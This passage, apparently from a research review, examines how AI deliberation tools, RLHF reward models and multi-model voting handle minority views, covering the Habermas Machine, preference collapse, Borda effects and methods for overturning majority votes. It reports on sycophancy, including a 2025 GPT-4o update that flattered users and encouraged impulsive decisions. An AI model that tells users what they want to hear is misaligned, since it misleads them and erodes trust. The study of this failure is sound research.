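Together, the two studies suggest that vagueness is a poor way to win over opponents, but that models often write vaguely unless asked not to.

### Adding a missing position

In the Habermas Machine, one model writes all the candidate statements. If none of them includes the pharmacist's objection, no voting rule can select a statement that does. In Habermolt, any agent can add a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing. The system places the new statement in the middle of the other agents' rankings until they reconsider them, so that it starts with no advantage or disadvantage.

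This helps only if the agents bring different views. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes, without consulting their users, resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic. The average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.75 for opinions written from notes and 0.65 for those written after an interview, although only 33 opinions were in the interview group. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

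Users can correct what their agent has said, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the website had ever revised one. A minority view can therefore disappear when an agent first writes down what its user thinks, before anyone votes. The pharmacist's agent, for example, might submit a standard opinion about hospital software and never mention the warnings.

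### Writing for the least satisfied member

Blair and Larson's system, in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), applies a fairness rule each time it adds a word or part of a word to a statement. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, writes complete drafts and then holds a vote.

The system represents each member with a language model whose instructions include that member's opinion. It treats a continuation as acceptable to a member if that member's model would have been likely to write it. At each step, it scores every partial statement by how well it suits the member it suits least, then keeps the top four and extends them. Keeping several matters because the safest next word is often noncommittal, and a sentence that starts controversially may become acceptable to everyone once it includes the right qualification.

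The researchers scored the finished statements by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, predicting the next word was as hard as picking from three equally likely options. For the least satisfied member, the new method's statements averaged 2.87 across three questions, while the original Habermas Machine's averaged 15.69.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement. Chinchilla wrote the Habermas Machine's statements, but Llama wrote the new statements and scored both sets. The Habermas Machine's statements may have scored worse simply because Llama assigns lower probability to another model's style, as Blair and Larson acknowledge. It is fairer to compare the method with choosing the best of four complete drafts by Llama, which scored 6.35. Even then, the method was tested on perplexity, the same measure it was searching to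 minimize. No people rated the statements. In a separate check with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the models' scores predicted the people's ratings only weakly.

Blair and Larson also prove a guarantee for a version that draws a statement at random from a set of possibilities. If, for example, one-fifth of the members left the group and took one-fifth of the probability with them, they could not use it to make any of them better off without making another worse off. This protects every minority in proportion to its size, but it applies to preferences as the models represent them. The researchers have no such guarantee for a single statement, which is what most committees need.

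### Critics of the goal

Some critics object to making agreement the aim, however the statements are worded. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine is built on a narrow idea of democracy, one that overrates agreement, keeps participation private, and reduces people to supplying opinions and rating texts. A commentary in Communications of the ACM adds that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, and that a machine that smooths them away removes some of the most useful parts of deliberation. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, think most specialists in deliberative democracy are too optimistic about such tools.

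Palomo Hernández also objects to how the researchers chose the topics. A language model proposed most of the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. This was a reasonable precaution with paid volunteers, but it means the minority results do not cover some of the disputes minorities feel most strongly about.

Tessler and colleagues anticipate the main criticism and reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree. They point out that people often have to agree on a text before they can act together, as in a contract or a treaty. They accept that private mediation loses the body language and personal relationships of a real meeting, and they recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process with a balanced set of participants.

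The first reply is right in principle, because a statement that says "four of us support the closure and one does not, because some patients can come only on Saturdays" would preserve the objection. But the training rewarded statements that members ranked highly, whether or not those statements recorded a disagreement. Developers who want statements that record disagreements would have to ask for them or reward them.

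In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing down an opinion before seeing anyone else's reduced copied errors more than any other step, and the Habermas Machine requires everyone to do this. Because the opinions are private, the pharmacist would not have to interrupt a meeting or contradict a boss. But members see only the group statements, so a reason that the model leaves out cannot persuade anyone.

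### When the minority has the right answer

None of these studies gave a group a question with a known answer that only the minority got right. Their evidence is about dissent over values, so it does not show how the pharmacist's objection would fare. Tessler and colleagues state that the Habermas Machine does no fact-checking and that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

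The critique stage may help a lone correct member, because it gives them a second chance to explain, and revised statements did give minorities more weight. In Trouche and colleagues' experiment, a single student with a sound argument could convince a whole group, but the other students heard the argument directly. In the Habermas Machine, the argument has to get into a candidate statement, which then has to win a simulated election. The reward model predicts the other four members' first rankings from opinions they wrote before seeing the argument. If all four wrote that the schedule was safe, the model will probably predict that they prefer a statement saying so.

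An experimenter could test this with a task that has a known correct answer, such as Wason's four-card task, and groups in which one member has already solved it. The experimenter would measure how often the correct answer appears in the winning statement, before and after the critiques, and how many of the other members then adopt it.

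## Does training on pooled ratings remove minority judgements?

Members of a Habermas Machine group can criticise a statement that leaves them out, but people who rate a language model's outputs usually get no such chance. Developers train the model on pooled ratings, which combine many raters' judgements without keeping track of who gave which. A rater in the minority contributes ratings but never learns what effect they had.

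### From ratings to outputs

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output gets a score, r, and the scores predict how often raters will choose output A over output B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Developers pick the scores that best fit the raters' choices. If 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, the gap between the two scores is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The developers then train the language model to maximise this quantity:

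average reward − β × drift from the starting model

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. β sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a known solution to this problem, in which the trained model's probability of giving an output is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). The table applies that solution to the 70 to 30 split.

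| Share of outputs giving B before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 79% | 62% | 0.2% |

If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a penalty strength of 1 makes it reproduce the raters' split exactly. At 0.1, it gives B about once in 4,800 outputs. The reward model is the same in both cases, and it accurately records the 30% preference for B. So in this example, pooling the ratings preserves the minority's answer, which disappears later, when the developers train the language model to score highly. With no penalty, the model ends up always giving the majority's answer, even if the raters split 51 to 49.

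Pooling does lose information about how strongly people disagree, though. Halpern and colleagues pointed out that one comparison from each person isn't enough to tell whether people have weak preferences or strong, opposed ones.

Training that removes B is an improvement if A is the safe dose of a drug and B is a dangerous one. But if A and B are positions on closing the walk-in clinic, the same training removes a view that nearly a third of people hold.

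### Preference collapse

A starting model that already favours A creates a different problem. In the lower rows of the table, it favours A by nine to one, and B falls to 4.5% of outputs even at a penalty strength of 1. The penalty holds the model near its starting point, so it also preserves any leaning the model had before people rated its outputs. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better ratings would not prevent it.

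This bias works against whichever view the starting model rarely expressed, not against minority views as such. In the bottom row, the starting model favours B, the minority's answer, and B still makes up 79% of outputs at a penalty strength of 1.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real starting models are by generating pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. One response was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suggest that length may partly explain this, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. This weakens the evidence that opinions are lost, because a long response can be far less probable than a short one that expresses the same view, and a model can express any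 view in many wordings.

Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best possible model matches the reward model's split. A version adapted to produce readable text reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but the remaining mismatch was still far from zero. These figures compare the model with the reward model's preferences, not people's.

### Pooling as a vote

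The pooled scores follow the majority when there are only two answers, but may not when there are three or more. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters differ in ways that are missing from the reward model's input, such as their income or their understanding of the instructions, the model ranks outputs by Borda count. Here, an output's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the alternatives.

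This can favour a minority. Here is an example from their proof, transferred to the clinic, with 100 raters comparing three possible answers:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Close all weekend | Open on Saturday | Postpone the move |
| 30 | Open on Saturday | Postpone the move | Close all weekend |
| 10 | Postpone the move | Open on Saturday | Close all weekend |

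Closing wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. Opening on Saturday wins 40% against closing and 90% against postponing, an average of 65%, so it gets the highest reward even though 60 of the 100 raters would rather close. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head.

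The 40 who wanted the clinic open won only because there was a third answer, postponing the move. Without it, closing would have won by 60 to 40. The majority could also have won by misreporting its preferences. If the 60 had claimed to prefer postponing to opening on Saturday, the Saturday answer would have averaged 35% and closing would have come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' opening example has the opposite result. A company asks students whether they want its college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Most of its customers are well off and slightly prefer other information, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, but students who need the grant may never hear of it.

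A better formula cannot fully fix this, because no method that uses only raters' choices between answers can always rank the answers by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this with an example of two populations. In the first, half the raters would gain three points from answer B instead of answer A, and the other half would lose one. In the second, half would gain one point and half would lose three. B is better on average for the first population and worse for the second, but if everyone picks the answer that suits them, both populations split evenly.

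The Borda result holds exactly only under idealised conditions, including unlimited data and an equal chance of each pair of outputs being compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes while developers are still collecting ratings.

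Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained actual reward models on a public set of ratings in which some choices were for the more helpful reply and others for the less harmful one. GPT-3.5 relabelled half of the data so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of choices. The two standards had equal shares of the data, so mixing them weakened a clear objection to harmful replies even though no majority outvoted it.

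The researchers' alternative gives each output a range of scores instead of a single score, and the range is wide where raters seem to disagree. In the better of two versions, judging replies by the bottom of the range cut the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### When one group supplies most of the ratings

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' choices. The table shows how often the model predicted each group's choices correctly.

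| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

For a minority of one-third, the reward model's accuracy was already slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing, and most of the drop had happened by then. A developer could easily miss this, because even when the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, accuracy averaged over a test set with the same mix of people would be about 69%, almost the same as when the groups were equal in size.

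Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how badly a single reward must serve a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the ratings shrinks. Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each, and then repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

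In three pairs of simulated groups, language models trained this way beat the starting model an average of 57% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45% for models trained on a single reward from a 10 to 1 mixture. The majority did no worse with the new method, under which its average was 57%, compared with 55% under the old.

That looks like a gain without a tradeoff, but the tests were small, with 50 prompts each, and GPT-4 acted as both the raters and the judge. In a separate demonstration, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, but groups that disagree about whether the clinic should open may have no such compromise. *MPO* (2025), which builds on this work, also reports notable practical limitations in MaxMin-RLHF and proposes mixing models after training.

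### How much satisfaction pooling can cost

A model can neglect a minority and still please people on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether ordinary training achieves even high average satisfaction. They defined a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any permitted model could give people to the average satisfaction they get from the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average satisfaction that was possible.

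The answer depends on how reliably raters choose what suits them. Let s stand for that reliability, and let satisfaction run from 0 to 1. At s = 5, a rater who would be 0.2 points happier with one answer picks it 73% of the time, and one who would be a full point happier picks it 99% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this figure:

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

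The value is 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.53 at s = 5. More reliable raters make the problem worse because wavering on close calls reveals how strongly a rater prefers an answer, and that information is lost when the rater always picks the preferred one.

Ordinary training does worse than this minimum. When drift is unrestricted and s is large, its distortion is at least about s, which is about twice the minimum, and when drift is restricted the distortion can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues find the same for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback, which adapts the maximal lottery to language models, reaches the minimum in every setting they studied.

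However, Nash learning does not protect minorities. In the clinic example, closing beats both other answers by 60 to 40, so without a drift limit the method would always recommend closing. The Borda count has a weaker guarantee but happens to choose the answer the other 40 prefer. Worst-case figures also don't measure how much satisfaction a typical model loses.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee from the whole population to many groups at once, even overlapping ones. Their method needs one comparison from each person, but developers have to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. The model can then give different answers to different people. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This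 means it got about 93% of what the best single policy for that group would have given it, instead of 78%.

Protecting small groups still takes many raters. For the same margin of error, a group that makes up 1% of the population requires ten times as many raters overall as one that makes up 10%. If knowing people's group doesn't help predict what they want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before. Coffee is also an easy case, because one person's cup does not affect anyone else's.

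### What raters' disagreements contain

All of this assumes that raters who disagree hold different preferences. Three studies from 2026 bear on whether they do.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to questions on subjects such as language, religion and work. Each of 107 prompts came with three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so keeping only one would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted. The researchers give the year of Malaysia's independence as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963.

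The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged, and if they had ticked answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority approval. Their written reasons suggest that they were not ticking at random. For example, one participant accepted an answer about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and office habits. But we cannot tell from the 79% how many of the accepted answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints.

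Most judges approved of the discarded answers, so these were not minority views either. The top answers tied in 44 of the prompts, and a reward model trained on those judgements could give tied answers equal scores. Discarding one of them would require a further step, such as the hard training in the worked example.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". That share would be at most a third if disagreements were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels.

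The disputes do not seem to come from careless reading. Labellers also highlighted the words they had based their decision on, and in 73% of pairs who disagreed at this boundary, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

The researchers then trained a text classifier on the majority's labels. Its accuracy was 80% on posts where the labellers had agreed and 58% on disputed ones, where it chose an outvoted labeller's answer 29% of the time. When it misclassified a post at the hate/offensive boundary, its confidence still averaged 71%. Training on the full spread of labels did not significantly improve accuracy. Modelling 106 labellers separately and averaging the results reduced confidence in those errors to 50% but lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%. These accuracy figures treat the majority's label as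 the right answer, so some of the gap between agreed and disputed posts was inevitable. A careful new labeller would also often disagree with the majority on a post that split people two to one.

The studies by Chua and colleagues and by Muhumuza and colleagues show what is missing from data that record only a single label or a single winner. Neither group trained a reward model on human preferences, so the effect on a chatbot is an inference.

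Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that not every disagreement reflects a difference in values. They looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar material twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, they differed by that much in 36% of cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 points in one wording and 0 in another.

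The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and it overstates the problem because one prompt really was more harmful in four of them. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of ratings still differed by more than 15 points. Some disagreement between people may therefore come from inconsistency in each person's ratings rather than from different views. If two raters have identical views but each would repeat their own choice only 80% of the time, they would agree with each other 80% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but nobody can tell how much of the remaining 27% was dissent without asking each contractor the same questions twice.

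Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Consistent raters scored prompts as more harmful by an average of 13 points. The researchers interpret this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering can therefore remove people with moderate or mixed views along with those who weren't paying attention, and some of those removed may hold a real minority view.

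In Gölz and colleagues' model, wavering is useful because it reveals a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it sometimes does, but a person who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 another probably has no preference about it.

### When raters prefer a pleasing mistake

If most raters can recognise the right answer, training on pooled ratings makes a model more accurate than the average rater. In the worked example, a mistake that 30% of raters make almost disappears from the outputs. But training suppresses correct minority judgements in the same way, so when 70% of raters prefer a wrong answer, hard training leaves the right answer in about one output in 4,800.

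One cause of such majorities is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies and found that, other things being equal, a reply was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs. The researchers also wrote replies to users who had stated a common misconception. People usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher almost half the time.

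So raters do not generally want to be misled, but they reward a pleasing mistake when they cannot recognise it. That is when a group most needs the few people who can. On a question about overlapping allergy warnings, a pharmacist among the raters might choose the reply that corrects the mistake while everyone else chooses the reassuring one. The pharmacist's choice would have the same weight as any other rater's in training the reward model.

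OpenAI has described a similar problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

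Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results looked good in the standard evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. The company launched the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The minority judgement was lost twice. During training, a reward for immediate approval outweighed signals that favoured candour. At the launch meeting, managers heard the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the aggregate results. A better method of combining ratings might have prevented the first loss but not the second.

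OpenAI later committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when user trials look good. It did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier models that turned out to be fine, so this case, like Challenger, is poor evidence of how often such doubts are right.

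## How often is the outvoted minority right, and how can one tell?

To find out how often doubts like those of OpenAI's testers are right, someone has to count every disagreement, including those where the majority was right. Researchers can do this with language models by asking them many questions with known answers and recording each split vote.

### Counting the splits

*Minority Sentinel* reports how often the outvoted model was right in debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, three models from different companies. The models answered 1,754 questions from six public tests, on subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense, and then debated for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the outvoted model was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

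An outvoted minority can be right one time in four even when nothing has gone wrong. If three independent agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, the outvoted agent in a two-to-one split is right exactly 25% of the time. So a one-in-four rate alone is not evidence that the majority silenced anyone. The rate also leaves out agents that had the right answer and gave it up during the debate.

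The rate at which the minority was right ranged from 14% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference, to 47% on CommonsenseQA. The study counts the majority as right in the other 511 splits, although both sides can be wrong on a multiple-choice question. That count is hard to reconcile with the overall results, because it would mean that unanimous votes were right no more often than split ones.

When the majority is wrong, sometimes every minority answer is wrong too. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three open models answer each of 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times, and took each model's most frequent answer as its vote. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, with a margin of error from 32% to 56%, so even a perfect judge choosing among the responses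 could have raised accuracy only to 87.7%.

Newer models also outvote right answers on harder questions. In *PoTRE* (2026), Kankariya and Arık had four models each answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level problems, using four different reasoning procedures. Depending on the model, on about 6% to 10% of the questions, one procedure found the right answer but a wrong answer got more votes. Even when all four of Gemini 3 Flash's procedures gave the same answer, it was right only about half the time.

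### Deciding when to overturn a vote

*Minority Sentinel* trains a small program to pick out the splits where the minority should win, using 22 measurements of the debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, whether it added new arguments, and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, including how many different answers the agents gave at the start. The other eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning, such as whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic. GPT-4o reads the debate but isn't given the correct answer.

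The program uses many small decision trees, fitted to split votes with known answers, to combine these measurements into a probability that the minority is right. It overturns the vote only if that probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each test, between 0.60 and 0.94. They compared the program with two simpler rules.

| Rule for split votes | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in overall accuracy |
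|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o corrected more errors than the program did, but it overturned so many correct votes that the group would have done better without it. The researchers suggest that it misses the same errors that the debaters miss.

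The program did not do best where minorities were most often right. In school mathematics, the minority was right in only 21% of splits, but the program recovered 11 of the 16 correct minority answers and introduced no errors. On CommonsenseQA, it recovered three of 54 and introduced two errors. An agent can point to a wrong step in a calculation, but a common-sense question may have several plausible answers.

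The gain of 1.7 points is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same splits they used to report the results. A single threshold for all six tests gave a gain of at most 1.1 points. The program's mistakes also show why overturning votes is risky. In six of its nine errors, the majority had argued reasonably, and the mistaken minority looked much like a correct one because it had held firm, offered apparently new arguments or sounded confident.

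### Rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang call any replacement of the majority's answer an override. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Swapping one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy unchanged. If there are N cases, O overrides, R rescues and D regressions, then:

change in accuracy = (R − D) / N = (O / N) × (R / O − D / O)

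The first fraction, O / N, is how often the method overrides the vote. The bracket is the share of overrides that are rescues minus the share that are regressions. Separating the two factors matters because a method can introduce few errors just by rarely overriding the vote.

Ma and Zhang generated eight more responses to each question and overrode the vote only if enough of those responses agreed on a different answer. The responses came from the same model reasoning again, from programs the model wrote and a computer ran, or from a second model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and separates second models that were more accurate than the first from those that were less accurate.

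| Source of the new responses | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, reasoning again | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Asking the same model to reason again helped little. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses gave the wrong answer again in 31% of cases, and in another 60% no answer appeared in five or more responses.

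Programs did better. When five had to agree, they changed 5% of the votes. Of these changes, 56% were rescues and 13% were regressions, which gives the gain of about 2.1 points. Requiring six to agree eliminated the regressions and lost few rescues. Running the programs may explain the benefit. In a small side test with one model, running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict the same programs' output changed no votes. However, the gain came from only five questions, and a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

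The large gains from a more accurate second model are misleading. The weakest of the three models was right 69.6% of the time alone and 83.6% when the strongest could override it. But a simple vote over the strongest model's eight responses was right 84.0% of the time, so the weaker model's 16 responses added nothing. Similarly, a hospital that knows its pharmacist is the best judge of allergy warnings should ask the pharmacist first, rather than hold a vote and then decide whether to overturn it. However, Ma and Zhang needed an answer key to learn which model was better, and a group often has no record of how accurate its members have been.

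A model can also read the competing answers and choose between them. When Kankariya and Arık tried this, the model recovered 22% to 41% of the correct answers that had been outvoted. They report a net gain of 2.1 to 2.4 points, but that figure doesn't subtract any correct majority answers that the model rejected.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model on a mix of hard and easy questions so that it would learn to recover correct minority answers without discarding correct majority ones. It outperformed majority voting on several benchmarks. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes a system that compares the agents' reasoning only where it diverges. In the best cases, it was five points more accurate than a majority vote and three points more accurate than a model acting as judge.

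More agreement can also correct a wrong majority, as long as it comes from voters who make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 solutions to each problem from one strong model and had different models assess them. On every benchmark that was not already nearly solved, agreement across models was the best way to choose a solution without knowing the answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

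A group can ask each member to predict how the others will answer, instead of studying the arguments. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose the votes and predictions are as follows.

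| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 75% | 25% |
| Actual vote | 60% | 40% |
| Difference | −15 points | +15 points |

"Yes" wins the vote, but "no" is surprisingly popular, so the method chooses "no".

The reasoning compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes given that it is not. People know these rates but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than the average prediction and "no" gets more. In practice, people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also expect most others to get the question wrong, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because both sides were about equally confident.

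Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 questions and found 21.3% fewer errors than with majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, partly because people mostly predicted close votes on the general knowledge questions, which left the method few chances to change the result. Counting votes can hide expertise, as it did among art professionals. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority recognised this only 10% of the time. Most of them knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every person. The surprisingly popular method judged a work expensive when only about 25% of the professionals voted that it was.

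The method cannot supply knowledge that nobody has, and it fails if the available evidence is misleading. Someone who wants an option to win can also cheat by predicting little support for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people for honest answers and accurate predictions.

The method is also harder to trust in small groups. If four of the hospital's five reviewers expect everyone to approve the weekend move, and the pharmacist expects to be the only objector, the average prediction is that 4% will object. The actual share is 20%, which is higher than predicted, so the method selects the objection. But it would also select any other lone objection that the rest had not foreseen, even a mistaken one.

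The surprisingly popular method has done poorly with language models. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four other ways of combining answers, using five open models and 25 responses per model to each question. None consistently beat taking a single response. The method needs a minority that knows the answer and expects the majority to miss it, and the researchers rarely found such a minority among models. The models predicted one another's answers well but were poor at recognising which answers were right.

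Their errors also tended to coincide. Even when shown a string of random characters and told to pick A, B, C or D, some pairs of models made choices that correlated at up to 0.35. The results on the hardest test, 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, are difficult to interpret. The main text reports that choosing the surprisingly unpopular answer would have been right 80% of the time, while an appendix reports that the surprisingly popular method produced large gains there.

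*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for the poor results. It proves that if models do at least as well as guessing and make independent errors, the right answer has a larger expected lead under majority voting than under the surprisingly popular method. In a simulation with four agents and two options, majority voting was right 85% of the time and the surprisingly popular method 80%.

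Their alternative reverses the comparison. It first uses past answers to work out how often each pair of models agrees, which requires no answer key. It then compares the actual vote with the vote one would expect if each model had changed its answer. This method beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.1 points on three real datasets, although the best single model did even better on a broad test of academic knowledge.

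### Clues in how a group came to agree

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied whether one can tell from the course of a discussion if the final agreement is sound. They used a medical system that generates eight answers to a multiple-choice question. If the answers differ, it retrieves medical documents and tries again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, answers that were unanimous in the first round were wrong 13.4% of the time. By the fourth round, 58.2% of final answers were wrong. An instruction to aim for greater certainty, given to the model from the second round on, may contribute to this.

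The researchers measured minority persistence, the share of rounds in which the longest-lasting alternative still had a supporter, but it was of little use. Using all 34 of their measures, they ranked a right final answer above a wrong one 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the measures of minority behaviour, the figure was 69.7%. With only the level of agreement in the first round, it was 67.7%.

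Measures of how the vote developed mostly tracked the question's difficulty. A minority that lasts for several rounds is therefore a reason to doubt the majority's answer, but a weak reason to adopt the minority's. This limit matters because Moscovici found that consistency helps a minority persuade people, and a wrong minority can be just as consistent as a right one. Similarly, Hao and colleagues could predict which agents would give way, but not whether those agents should.

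When a vote is unanimous, there is no minority to observe. In such cases, Wang and colleagues had the model search for documents that might contradict the agreed answer, then answer again using those documents. Across three sets of questions, this overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The content of the documents mattered, since telling the model to reconsider without any documents overturned no answers.

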